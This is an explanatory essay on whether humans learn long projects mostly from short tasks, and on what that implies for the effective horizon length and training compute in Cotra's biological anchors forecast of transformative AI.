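# How human experts become competent at long projects after completing only a few, and what this implies for AI training compute

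## The counting argument and the forecast it is aimed at

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much computation it would take to train a system that can complete long projects, such as developing a drug, turning a company round or settling an open question in science. In such projects, months or years pass before anyone can tell whether the effort succeeded. People seem to become good at this work after finishing very little of it, and forecasters disagree partly because they draw different conclusions from this about machines.

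A biologist with a thirty-five-year career will complete about thirty lines of research if each takes about a year to go from an idea to a result that holds up or fails. An executive will complete fewer projects, perhaps ten, because it may take three to five years to learn whether a merger or a new product line was a good idea. Yet universities and boards of directors trust such people with the next project, and most observers think that trust is reasonable, even though someone who had finished thirty games of chess would still be a beginner.

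The counting argument starts from that mismatch. The argument is that people complete so few long projects in a career that they must learn the skill mostly from something else. Some forecasters add that people learn it from short tasks, such as reading a paper, fixing an instrument or handling a difficult meeting, where they can tell within minutes or hours whether the task went well. If an AI system could learn long projects the same way, it would not need vast numbers of year-long training episodes, and training it would take far less compute than one influential forecast allowed for.

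### What the forecast estimates

That forecast comes from Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes grants to reduce the risks of AI. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train one "transformative" model with the methods of 2020. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra defined this more precisely as a tenfold speed-up in economic growth, so that the world economy doubles about every two and a half years instead of about every twenty-five. The rest of the forecast estimates when somebody will be able and willing to pay for that much computation.

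The draft runs to more than 200 pages. Epoch AI's guide to it, *Grokking Bioanchors*, suggests that few people have read the whole thing, though it has probably shaped the views of many AI safety researchers. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, summarized the draft's overall forecast as a median date of about 2050, with roughly a 15% chance by 2036. Some of the inputs have aged badly. Using data from 2020 to 2025, a later retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts the actual yearly growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) above Cotra's figure. This difference affects the forecast dates but leaves open how much long experience a model needs in the first place.

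The "anchors" in the title are quantities from biology that stand in for a machine nobody has built, chief among them the computing power of the human brain. Cotra counts computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and for the anchors that matter here she uses this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of work or experience a person gets through in one second, whatever the speed of the machine. Cotra's central value is about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain, partly because the things engineers design still tend to lag behind what evolution produced.
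- P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model that training sets. Cotra's central value is about 3 × 10¹⁴. She reached it from F, by looking at how many operations present-day networks perform for each parameter they have and settling on a ratio of about thirty.
- K × P^α is the number of data points it takes to set that many parameters. Researchers estimate the constants K and α from past training runs and from theory. Cotra's central value for α is 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data.
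- H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds per data point: how much experience a learner must process, on average, to tell whether a change to it made it better or worse.

F times H is therefore the compute needed for one data point, and the rest of the formula gives the number of data points the training run needs.

In Filan's (2021) interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra gives several examples of what could count as one data point. A language model guesses the next word and gets immediate feedback on how good the guess was. A model that plays the strategy game StarCraft gets a win or a loss after ten minutes. A student may spend an hour on a hard mathematics problem before checking the answer. At the far end, an animal lives for some years and either reproduces or doesn't, so its whole life provides one data point.

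An example from the report shows how much the horizon affects the estimated cost. Cotra estimated the cost of training a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed a model between a bee and a mouse in size, with three billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, and a horizon of one hour, since people need hours to get good at a new game. Training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at a generous 2020 price. With a horizon of one second and the other assumptions unchanged, the same formula gives less than $60,000.

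Cotra thought any value of H from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible for a transformative model. She split this range into three classes of equal width on a logarithmic scale and estimated a distribution of training compute for each.

| Horizon class | Range of H | Median H | Median training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | about 32 seconds | about 10³¹ FLOP |
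| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | about 8.8 hours | about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | about 1 year | about 10³⁸ FLOP |

The training compute rises by a factor of ten million from the top row to the bottom. The formula accounts for a factor of one million, because a year is about a million times as long as 32 seconds. The published medians come from wide distributions and do not scale exactly with H. In her report, Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty for this family of estimates. Talking to Filan, she ranked it second for the forecast as a whole, behind the computing power of the brain, which enters into all her anchors.

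Cotra distinguished long horizons from noisy signals, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a model sorts photographs and a coin flip decides whether it is told if it was right. The signal is noisy, but training on more photographs solves the problem, and the model can process them in parallel. If the task is to make a pot of coffee, the feedback may be perfectly clear, but it comes only after the model has walked to the kitchen, filled the pot and waited. To shorten that wait, someone must design rewards for the steps along the way. Cotra also had reason to think that horizons would grow. The Atari-playing systems of 2015 trained as if only the next seven seconds mattered, while the systems that played StarCraft and Dota around 2020 looked five to ten minutes ahead, and useful work in the world seemed likely to require longer horizons still. Her main reason for taking horizons of months or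 years seriously was that evolution may have needed whole lifetimes to select for the ability to learn efficiently.

### Thirty episodes against ten trillion

The counting argument is aimed at the long-horizon case. *Forecasting transformative AI timelines using biological anchors* (Shah, 2020), an issue of Rohin Shah's newsletter on AI alignment, simplified Cotra's calculation by putting the central values straight into the formula. A model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters then needs about 10¹³ data points. If each data point takes a subjective year, the training run contains ten trillion subjective years of work. If all eight billion people alive each finished one year-long project every year, they would need more than 1,200 years to complete that many.

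Shah's count is, if anything, low. Dividing Cotra's median estimate of training compute for the long-horizon class by F and by the number of seconds in a year gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ episodes, thirty times Shah's figure. The difference hardly matters for a comparison with people, since the biologist gets only thirty episodes.

Cotra imagines such an episode as a model spending a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel, then getting feedback from a human overseer. Those years might pass in a few hours on fast hardware. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, one subjective year takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is roughly three times the compute used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft system, which Shah describes as the most compute-intensive run in any published paper at the time. Thirty one-year episodes would take about 10²⁵ FLOP, a millionth of even the short-horizon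 total. So if a machine could learn from as few long projects as a person does, those projects would add almost nothing to the compute needed for training.

The brain's size can't explain the difference either. Cotra uses figures of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ for the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, in the brain, so a person has about as many connections to adjust as the model has parameters. If the scaling rule behind the formula applied to people, and all their data points were long projects, thirty projects would be far too few.

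### The premises

The full argument requires five premises. A "complete feedback episode" is one project carried through to the outcome that settles whether it succeeded.

1. In a career, a person goes through a few dozen complete feedback episodes at most, and so few cannot teach the skill of running long projects. Anyone who thinks that a well-prepared learner can get a great deal out of thirty outcomes denies this.
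2. Many of these people are nevertheless competent at long projects. The view that experts with few outcomes are less competent than they seem denies this, and leaves less skill to explain.
3. Final outcomes are the relevant feedback for learning to do long projects. The view that experts get far more feedback than final outcomes denies this: the biologist sees pilot data, hears from reviewers and watches other people's projects fail, long before the verdict on her own.
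4. Nothing but learning on short tasks fills the gap between so few outcomes and so much competence. The view that evolution made people efficient learners denies this, because it credits natural selection with much of the work.
5. What holds for people holds for AI systems. Anyone who thinks that present training methods carry less over from short tasks to long ones than a human brain does denies this.

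The conclusion of the counting argument is that an AI system can become competent at long projects mostly by training on short tasks, with few complete feedback episodes, and that H therefore lies towards the short end of Cotra's range.

The view that long projects draw on skills learned in short tasks accepts all five. Its weak point is the claim that nothing else fills the gap, because the argument reaches short tasks by elimination and so depends on having a complete list of alternatives. The number thirty can't rule out those alternatives by itself. A person with an inborn gift for planning, a person with an excellent mentor and a person who had practised on thousands of small problems would all show the same thirty outcomes at the end of a career. If the premises about competence and feedback hold, the count establishes that most of the competence came from something other than final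 outcomes, but other evidence is needed to identify the source.

Extending the argument from people to machines is also difficult, because machines learn far less from each example. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, while Cotra estimates that AlphaStar played for 400,000 subjective years. A learner that needs so much more practice might also need far more than thirty long projects, even if most of its skill comes from short ones. But the extra practice might all be at short tasks, so the need for more data doesn't settle how many long projects it would need.

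This part of the argument can at least be tested by experiment. Cotra told Filan that her view could change depending on how much compute a model needs to learn a puzzle game such as *Baba Is You* from a large supply of levels. Good players may need an hour to solve a level, and the game gives no score until they do. If the training compute fits a horizon of half an hour to an hour, the cases in her forecast with longer horizons and more compute stand. If the model learns with much less, the time between rewards is a poor guide to the effective horizon, and she should give much more weight to the short-horizon estimate. She said in 2021 that nobody had studied effective horizon length directly.

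The long-horizon estimate can also be challenged without counting anyone's outcomes. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay on forecasting AI progress, argues that very few tasks take a year in the way that fixing one simple bug takes an hour, because work that takes several person-years can and should nearly always be split into milestones that different people work on in parallel. The essay allows one possible exception, a mathematician who struggles with a single hard conjecture for a year before a breakthrough. If the essay is right, the executive's ten ventures and the biologist's thirty lines of research are the wrong things to count, since each contains hundreds of smaller pieces of work. But someone still has to choose the pieces and notice when they don't fit together, and how well they chose may not be clear until the project ends. The more a project depends on such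 choices, the more the count of final outcomes matters.

### Where the argument comes from

The earliest form of the argument in this debate is a remark in Cotra's report, the forecast it is now used against. Among her reasons for thinking that horizons might turn out shorter, Cotra suggested that some behaviour learned on short problems would carry over to longer ones, as a model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can add numbers longer than any it has seen. She expected some of this because people can act to bring about outcomes much more than a generation away. This is the counting argument with a count of zero, since someone who plants an oak wood for great-grandchildren has never completed an episode of that length, and natural selection, on Cotra's account, acted mostly on outcomes within a generation. However, the remark concerns what people are able to attempt and is little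 evidence of how good they are at it.

In October 2020 Shah made a different argument against the long horizons. Even if a scientist needs a year to produce the equivalent of one data point, a year at forty hours a week is about 2,000 working hours, or seven million seconds. That is near the bottom of Cotra's long class, which runs from a million to a billion seconds, and Shah thought even 2,000 hours was a very conservative overestimate. Partly for this reason, he gave more weight to shorter horizons. Cotra had put 20% on short horizons, 30% on medium and 15% on long, with the rest on other anchors or on none. Shah put 30% on short, 40% on medium and 10% on long.

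Shah's 2,000-hour remark makes a different point from the counting argument, though people sometimes treat it as the argument's origin. The remark limits how long one data point can be, while the counting argument says that hardly any data points of that length are necessary. Shah's limit is about a quarter of Cotra's median of one full year. That is a small reduction in a range of seven orders of magnitude, and the model would still have to get through ten trillion working years.

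In January 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, applied the idea of a horizon to the learner rather than the task, in a written debate with Shah about how much data AI would need. He suggested that people have a tiny average horizon, perhaps about a second, because their brains update all the time. Evolution might have tuned people so finely that they can manage with such a short horizon, he thought, or a short horizon might be all that anyone needs. Shah replied that this confused two things, since a horizon belongs to a task and the brain's updating belongs to a learning method. Kokotajlo answered that Cotra's definition multiplies the number of samples by the subjective seconds each one takes during training, so it makes sense to ask what a given learner's average horizon was.

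Shah had the stronger case on the first point, because the fact that a brain changes every second does not show that each change is informed by anything. The biologist's synapses change throughout a year-long experiment, and some of those changes may be for the worse in ways that only the result will reveal. But he and Kokotajlo agreed on a point that turned out to matter more, which was that a training run can include some long tasks and still have a short average horizon. Shah described a run in which most of the training goes into predicting text or other data, where feedback is immediate, and a final stage that uses little compute then adjusts the model to the long task. He remembered this as an important reason for the weight he had put on short horizons. Kokotajlo answered that people largely do the same. Their exchange contained most of the argument, though neither of them estimated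 how many long projects a person finishes.

Shah and Kokotajlo also tested how much the choice of horizon changes the forecast. When Shah put all the weight on short horizons in his version of Cotra's model, the median date moved about ten years earlier, to 2041. Kokotajlo did the same in his own version and got 2031. Both had changed other settings as well, so the ten-year gap between their results can't be attributed to horizons. A difference of seven orders of magnitude in training compute moves Shah's forecast by only a decade or so, partly because he, like Cotra, had given little weight to long horizons in the first place.

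Forecasters later supplied the count and made the bolder claim that someone educated entirely on hard, varied assignments of about eight hours each would probably succeed at a year-long project after a shaky start, with no feedback except from the project itself. University teachers have reason to doubt this. Students who have written only three-paragraph essays tend to flounder when they first face a long paper that demands serious reading, and most people who do research well have already completed a few projects of similar length. Both sides accept that a few long projects are enough, but they disagree about whether those projects complete a nearly finished skill or teach something that no amount of shorter work could.

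## How much a few dozen outcomes can teach

The premises of the counting argument are that people finish few long projects and that no one can learn to run the next one from so few outcomes. Career records show roughly how many projects people finish, but the number depends heavily on what counts as a project.

### How many projects people finish

Published papers are the easiest output to count in science. Huang, Gates and colleagues (2019), in *Historical comparison of gender inequality in scientific careers across countries and disciplines*, reconstructed 1.5 million publishing careers that ended between 1955 and 2010. Men published an average of 13.2 papers over about eleven years, and women 9.6 over about nine. Scientists who stay longer better represent the people universities trust with the next project. Kwiek and Szymula (2026), in *Survivors in science*, followed 41,424 scientists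 who first published in 2000 and were still publishing in the early 2020s. By 2023, the women in science, engineering and medicine had averaged 44 papers and the men 54. In economics, the women had averaged 24 and the men 28.

Those totals include papers on which the scientist was one of many helpers. *Authorship and citation patterns of highly cited biomedical researchers* (Perneger, 2023) studied 18,231 leading health researchers, who averaged 188 papers each. On average, they were the sole author of 9, first author of 30, last author of 55 and a middle author of 94. In biomedicine the first author has usually done most of the work and the last usually heads the laboratory, so these researchers did most of the work on about 40 papers and supervised another 55. Paper totals have also grown faster than the number of projects. *Researchers' Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in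 a Century* (Fanelli and Larivière, 2016) found that scientists' early-career totals have risen in recent decades, but their publication rate adjusted for co-authorship has not. Longer lists of authors would explain the difference.

A paper may also be one step in a longer research programme. If each programme takes five to seven years, a thirty-five-year career has room for five to seven in a row, each with several papers. The biologist's thirty lines of research fall somewhere between the number of programmes and the number of papers.

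Chief executives finish fewer projects. *H2 2025 Equilar CEO Tracker* (Chen, 2026) reports a median tenure of 6.2 years for those who left large American companies in 2025. *Global CEO Turnover Index* (O'Kelley and Combe) reports a worldwide average of 9.0 years for departures in the first half of 2026, up from 6.6 a year earlier. If a venture takes three to five years, a typical chief executive has time to see one or two rounds of ventures through to a result. Few go on to lead a second company. Only 30 of the 131 new chief executives counted in the index had led a public company before, and that was the highest share for a first half-year in nine years.

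Many chief executives have never done the job before they start. Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026), a study by an executive search firm, covers 168 appointments at American listed companies, and 116 of the new chief executives had never run a whole company. Most had held a smaller version of the job, as head of a division or second-in-command. Spencer Stuart also finds that talented newcomers are more likely than veterans to perform better over time. This suggests that a whole tenure doesn't teach people a great deal, but the evidence is weak because boards may tend to appoint veterans to companies in trouble.

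Founders also complete few projects. Someone who spends five to ten years on each company could build three to seven in a career, and most founders probably build far fewer.

The lowest counts come from drug development. Clinical development alone took a median of ten years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026). Lombardino's *The Role of the Medicinal Chemist in Drug Discovery*, an older article, reports that most medicines took 12 to 24 years from the start of the project to launch. At that pace, a career has room for one to three such projects. About 10% of candidates that enter human trials win approval, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review of drug-testing methods. *Patient Participation in Clinical Trials of Oncology Drugs and Biologics Preceding Approval*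 found a similar rate for cancer drugs, with 13 of 120 approved within eight years. At 10%, a scientist who followed three candidates into trials would have about a 27% chance of seeing at least one approved.

In the American Council on Science and Health's *How Failure Leads To Innovation In Drug Discovery*, an industry scientist says that most colleagues in early research never work on a successful molecule. This is an opinion on an advocacy group's website, but the approval rates make it plausible. Even among 223 companies that had won approval for at least one new drug, few had won approval for another, according to a count reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

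### The information in thirty verdicts

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Thirty yes-or-no outcomes therefore carry at most thirty bits. In principle, that is enough to pick one strategy out of a billion, if every answer is correct and rules out half of the strategies that remain.

Real projects seldom split the candidate strategies evenly between those that predict success and those that predict failure, because people choose projects they hope will succeed. An outcome also provides less information when people could have guessed it. If a drug has a 10% chance of approval, learning whether it was approved provides at most 0.47 bits.

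Luck reduces the information further. Suppose each outcome reflects the quality of the decisions only three times in four, so that good decisions lead to failure a quarter of the time and bad ones to success equally often. The most that one outcome can then carry is

1 + ¾ log₂ ¾ + ¼ log₂ ¼ ≈ 0.19 bits

The 1 is the single bit that a perfectly reliable verdict would provide. The other two terms are negative and subtract the uncertainty that remains because any verdict may mislead. Thirty such outcomes carry under 6 bits in total, enough to pick one of about 50 strategies.

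The three-in-four figure is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If outcomes reflect the decisions nine times in ten, thirty of them carry about 16 bits, enough to pick one strategy out of roughly 60,000. If they do so six times in ten, thirty carry less than one bit, so a whole career of outcomes isn't enough to choose reliably between two strategies.

### Choosing among candidate rules

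Learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data a learner needs, has a standard result for someone who chooses from a fixed list of rules. It describes how many outcomes are enough to guarantee a good choice:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ))

- m is the number of outcomes the learner sees.
- N is the number of candidate rules, one of which is always right.
- ε (epsilon) is the error rate the learner will accept, meaning the share of future projects that the chosen rule judges wrongly.
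- δ (delta) is the chance that the learner ends up with a worse rule than that. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.
- ln is the natural logarithm, which grows slowly: ln 20 is about 3 and ln 1,000 is about 7.

A rule might be "a compound that fails a second animal test will fail in people". The learner drops every rule that has been wrong about a project and keeps one that has been right every time. A rule with an error rate above ε has less than a (1 − ε)^m chance of being right about all m projects, and that is smaller than e^(−εm), where e is about 2.718. With N rules on the list, the chance that any rule this inaccurate survives is at most N·e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives the formula.

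With thirty outcomes, 95% confidence and an acceptable error rate of 20%, the learner can choose among about 20 candidate rules. At a 10% error rate the number falls to one, so the learner can check a single rule but can't choose among several. The formula's rounding makes these limits slightly conservative. Without it, they are about forty rules at the 20% error rate and still one at 10%.

Someone with a longer list may still hit on a good rule, but without this guarantee. The guarantee also rests on two generous assumptions, that luck plays no part in the outcomes and that the learner can test every rule against every project. The second may hold for rules that predict which projects will succeed, but it doesn't hold for rules about how to run them. An executive who buys a competitor never finds out what would have happened if the company had developed the product itself. Luck can also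 hide which approach is better. If someone tries two approaches fifteen times each, and one has a 60% chance of succeeding each time and the other 40%, the better one will have more successes only about four times in five.

The table applies both calculations to different counts of projects.

| Completed projects | Example | Most bits, if outcomes reflect decisions three times in four | Candidate rules at 20% error | Candidate rules at 10% error |
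|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Drugs from start to launch | 0.6 | none | none |
| 10 | An executive's ventures | 1.9 | none | none |
| 30 | A biologist's lines of research | 5.7 | 20 | 1 |
| 50 | Papers of a long-serving scientist | 9.4 | 1,100 | 7 |
| 188 | All papers of a leading health researcher | 35 | 10¹⁵ | 7 million |

The number of rules that outcomes can distinguish between grows exponentially with the number of projects, so what counts as a project matters a great deal. The premise that experts learn from only a few projects is strongest for executives and drug developers, whose ten or fewer outcomes can't confirm even one rule to within a 20% error rate. It is weaker for a prolific scientist if every paper counts, though the researcher was a middle author on half of the 188 papers. Even if all of them count, the outcomes provide 35 bits, about as much information as four typed letters.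 That is enough to pick one strategy out of tens of billions, but a person would already need a good idea of what a sensible strategy looks like to narrow the possibilities to that many.

### Machines that learn from outcomes

AI developers face the same limit. They first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in huge amounts of text, a stage called pre-training. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted to make behaviour that scored well more likely. The score is often just pass or fail.

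Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information a model gets from pre-training and from reinforcement learning. In pre-training, each token provides up to 16 bits at first and about 3 later, when the model can guess most of the text. In reinforcement learning, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens on a hard mathematics problem and receive at most one bit, and only if it succeeds about half the time. For software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, Ord guesses that a model writes about a million tokens per attempt. It would get roughly a millionth as much information for the same computation as in pre-training. Year-long projects would require far more computation per bit.

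*LoRA Without Regret*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, supports the idea that models learn very little from pass-or-fail scores. The company's researchers trained a model with eight billion parameters on mathematics problems, adjusting either all of its parameters or only a small add-on with three million. The add-on did just as well in reinforcement learning, although small add-ons fell behind when the model learned from large sets of written examples. By the researchers' count, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provided at most 320,000 bits, which the add-on could easily store. The same method gives 5.3 million bits for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that a Chinese laboratory trained this way. A biologist with thirty outcomes has far fewer to learn from than either model had.

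Yet reinforcement learning has worked very well. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay replying to Ord's reasoning, suggests that the few bits are valuable because all of them concern success at the task, while most of what a model learns in pre-training has little to do with it. The essay reports strong gains after as few as ten training steps, but each step pools many attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 512 per step, so ten steps at that rate would mean about 5,000 outcomes. The essay also accepts that the method works only on models strong enough to succeed at the task some of the time before training starts, and that it could not teach a model language from scratch.

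*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of how little a capable model needs to change. The researchers left a model's seven billion parameters unchanged and used reinforcement learning to set thirteen extra numbers, totalling 208 bits. The model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 76% to 91%. The researchers suggest that it already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers. The paper also lists a score of 88%, taken from other researchers, for the model without this training on the same problems, so part of the gain may come from how the model presents its answers. But the training also raised its average over six mathematics tests, most of them harder, from 40% to 50%.

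Those 208 bits are only about seven times what thirty perfectly informative outcomes could provide. But the training method needed about 90,000 scored attempts to find them on the school problems, making four attempts at each of 7,500 problems and going through the whole set three times. A person who learns from thirty projects must get far more information from each outcome, or start much closer to the answer.

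So outcomes can help people choose among strategies they already have, but can't teach them to devise those strategies or carry them out. The choice may still matter a great deal. If fifty strategies differ widely in how well they work, 6 bits could make the difference between a good executive and a poor one, and perhaps no short task could provide those particular bits. We can't infer from this limit, or from the number of projects, where the rest of the skill came from.

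### Outcomes that come with reasons

One objection is that real outcomes contain more information than a yes or a no. When a drug fails in its last trial, the team also learns which patients it helped and at what dose it became toxic, and recording all that would take far more than one bit.

A graded result can provide more information than a pass or a fail. Ord notes that a score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory provide 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. Luck also limits how much a score can teach. Suppose a quarter of the variation in profit between ventures comes from the quality of the decisions and the rest from chance. If both follow a bell curve, a profit figure provides only about 0.2 bits about the decisions, however many decimal places it has. If decisions account for half of the variation, each figure provides half a bit, and thirty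 ventures provide 15 bits.

The reasons behind a result are harder to quantify, and people can learn a lot from a detailed account of a single event. The objection is therefore right that the 6-bit limit applies to verdicts and not to everything a person learns from a finished project. But relying on it means giving up the premise that final outcomes are the feedback that matters, because the team could have learned many of those details before it knew whether the drug would win approval. The details are also much more useful to someone who already knows the field. A pharmacologist who reads that a failed drug built up in the livers of older patients may choose doses differently for the next compound, while a first-year student with the same report would have little idea which of its hundreds of facts mattered.

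## The view that long projects draw on skills learned in short tasks

A pharmacologist can learn a lot from a report on one failed drug because they have already spent years working on smaller problems. People who hold the transfer view think nearly all skill at long projects comes from this kind of earlier work. Transfer means using a skill learned on one kind of task to do another. On this view, the few long projects that people finish only refine skills they have practised thousands of times on short tasks.

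### How short skills could add up to long ones

People may reach long-term decisions through many short steps of reasoning. Cotra gives the example of a founder who sells a company. The founder can explain that the offer was more than the company was worth. A higher price would have required many more users, and nobody had a good idea for finding them. Each step takes seconds or minutes, and a listener can judge it without waiting to see what becomes of the company. If a model learned to take such steps reliably, it could take thousands of them in a row, or work through a branching tree of options, to reach a decision that no single step could reach.

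Reasoning like this is slow, so developers would then train the model on the resulting answers until it could give them immediately. That quick judgement can serve as one step in still longer reasoning, and the cycle repeats. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned this way. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, a search procedure used those estimates to look many moves ahead, and the network then learned to suggest the moves the search had selected. A scientist who sees at a glance that an experiment won't work may have learned to do so similarly, by slowly reasoning through many such cases.

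AlphaGo Zero is weaker support for the transfer view than it looks, because it also learned to estimate who was ahead from the outcomes of millions of complete games. Without those outcomes, the network's predictions could have come to match its search results while both were wrong. A scientist who only thinks through research plans runs the same risk, because if every step rests on the same mistaken assumption, practice only teaches them to make that mistake faster.

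Long chains also need very reliable steps. If each step is right 99% of the time and a single error ruins the result, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time and a chain of 1,000 almost never does. A 50% chance of completing 1,000 steps would require an error rate below 0.07% per step. Hardly anyone is that reliable, so people who finish long projects must notice and repair most of their errors as they go. Checking is a short task, which supports the transfer view, but checking works only when an error shows up soon after someone makes it.

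Some strategies work at any length, as the rules of arithmetic do in Cotra's example. A model trained only on one-digit numbers can memorise all hundred sums, but there are a million sums of two numbers below 1,000, so it is easier to learn to add column by column and carry. The equivalent habits in a long project might be writing down the goal, splitting up the work, keeping records and comparing progress with the plan. Someone could learn all of these on an assignment of a few days. But unlike a longer sum, a longer project often requires new kinds of step, such as replacing a colleague who leaves or defending the budget for a second year.

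Long-term behaviour may also be so simple that a few examples are enough. Cotra describes a simulated creature with a complicated body that earns a reward only if it moves left for 10,000 time steps. Learning to move at all is hard, but the creature needs only a short time to find out whether a movement worked. The rule "keep going left" takes 10,000 steps to test and is very easy to learn. If learning to move takes N data points of one step each, and learning the direction takes M data points of 10,000 steps each, the average horizon is

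(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

With N at a million, the average is 1.1 steps when M is ten and still only 11 when M is 1,000. Rules such as "talk to customers before building anything" may be similar, since they take a few seconds to state but years to test. Thirty outcomes might be enough to choose between such rules, even if they were too few to learn anything more elaborate from.

Cotra didn't know how well the creature represents real training. Her real example was OpenAI's program for the video game Dota, which beat people through excellent fast fighting despite mediocre strategy. A game lasts about twenty minutes, and the program trained with a much shorter horizon. This is evidence that skills learned over short horizons can make up for weak strategy in a contest, but not that the strategy was easy to learn, because the program never learned it well. Cotra expected models to be best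 at whatever they had practised most, so a language model would lose track of a long story more often than it made grammatical errors. She also thought developers would need time to build the tools for these methods, which were more likely to bring effective horizons down to a few minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

### The parts of a two-year research project

Suppose a biologist spends two years finding out whether a species of gut bacterium protects mice from an infection. At forty hours a week, the project takes about 4,000 hours. The table gives rough guesses for how often she would do each part of the work and how soon she would learn whether she had done it well.

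| Part of the work | Times in two years | Usual wait for feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a paper and deciding whether to believe it | 500 | Hours to weeks, when a colleague objects or a method fails |
| Finding out why a procedure failed | 200 | Hours to days |
| Judging whether a result is real | 100 | Days to weeks, when she repeats the experiment |
| Designing an experiment | 50 | Days to weeks |
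| Deciding whether to carry on or stop | 4 | Months, and never for the option she rejected |
| Choosing the question | 1 | Two years or more |

If she worked at the same pace through a five-year doctorate, she had read about 1,250 papers, repaired 500 procedures and designed 125 experiments before she began the project. That much practice could plausibly make someone very good at the work in the top four rows, and the number of finished projects hardly matters for these skills.

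The bottom two rows are harder to explain this way, and the table leaves out the skill of making early choices that still suit the project much later. Suppose that in the second month she orders mice from a supplier whose animals already carry a related bacterium. Each experiment seems to go well at the time, but in the twentieth month a colleague points out that the related bacterium could explain all her results. To learn from this, she has to trace the failure back through hundreds of decisions to that order, a problem that AI researchers call credit assignment. Fixing a broken procedure gives her little practice at this, because the cause usually occurred only a few hours earlier.

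Some of these skills can be practised in short tasks. A student who picks a question for a three-week laboratory placement soon learns whether three weeks was long enough to answer it. This partly prepares the student to choose a two-year question, but that question must also still matter in two years, by which time other laboratories may have answered it.

If the leftover decisions take 200 of the 4,000 hours, the other 95% of the project is work she has practised on short tasks. But choosing a poor question can waste those 3,800 hours however well she does the work, so the share of hours is a weak guide to how much of the necessary skill she learned from short tasks.

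Short tasks don't always bring quick feedback. Cotra suggests that much of a venture capitalist's job consists of separate episodes of learning about a company and deciding whether to invest. Each assessment may take a week, but the investor may wait years to find out whether it was right.

### Chains of people who each stay a short time

Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI forecasts, gives a different argument for short horizons in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He says that most human projects take less than a year, or that people can at least split them into tasks that do. He suggests that the average employee may not stay at an AI company for more than a year, in which case successive employees who each work there for less than a year are already doing valuable work.

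The average stay is probably longer than a year. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) tracked hiring across the technology industry and found that, of the people hired over the previous two years, Anthropic had kept 80%, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64% (Fortune, 2025). If a company hires steadily for two years and people leave at a constant rate, 64% retention means half of new employees stay for at least 17 months, and 80% means half stay for about three years. For comparison, the median private-sector worker in the United States had been with their current employer for 3.5 years in January 2024, though that counts only their time so far (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Median tenure with current employer was 3.5 years*).

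Still, many people at AI companies have been there for less than a year because the companies are growing. Fortune (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, and OpenAI hired 5.7. If a company doubles its staff in a year, at least half of them will be in their first year. These newcomers join projects that other people started and presumably do useful work on them, so part of Alexander's argument holds.

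However, someone who is new to a company isn't necessarily new to long projects. John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, left Google for Anthropic in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Axios also says that such departures can interrupt research, which depends on trust, knowledge that builds up inside an institution, and teams that work together for a long time. Losing a researcher would matter much less if people could easily hand over half-finished research.

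A stricter test is whether a capable stranger could take over a project after reading the notes and talking briefly to the person who is leaving. Routine software maintenance might pass, but a half-formed theory probably wouldn't, because much of it exists only in one person's head. The people on a project also don't all change at once, so a manager who remembers why the team rejected an approach two years ago may be doing the long-term part of the work for everyone else.

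Alexander's argument also concerns the length of task that a trained worker must handle, while Cotra's H concerns how much experience a learner needs for each piece of feedback. Each person in a chain could do three months of useful work but have needed many years to learn how. Tasks that Alexander counts as short can also be long enough to matter in Cotra's formula. He cites a guess by the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, that AI systems would have to handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months before they could seriously speed up their own development. If H were one month, Cotra's formula would still require about 80,000 times as much compute as it does at 32 seconds.

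### What psychologists have found about transfer

For more than a century, psychologists have studied how much practice at one task helps with another. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested the popular idea that hard study of any subject trains the mind in general. They had people practise judging the areas of small rectangles until they were much more accurate, then tested them on larger rectangles and other shapes. People improved on those too, but only about a third to a half as much. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice carries over only to the extent that two tasks share "identical elements".

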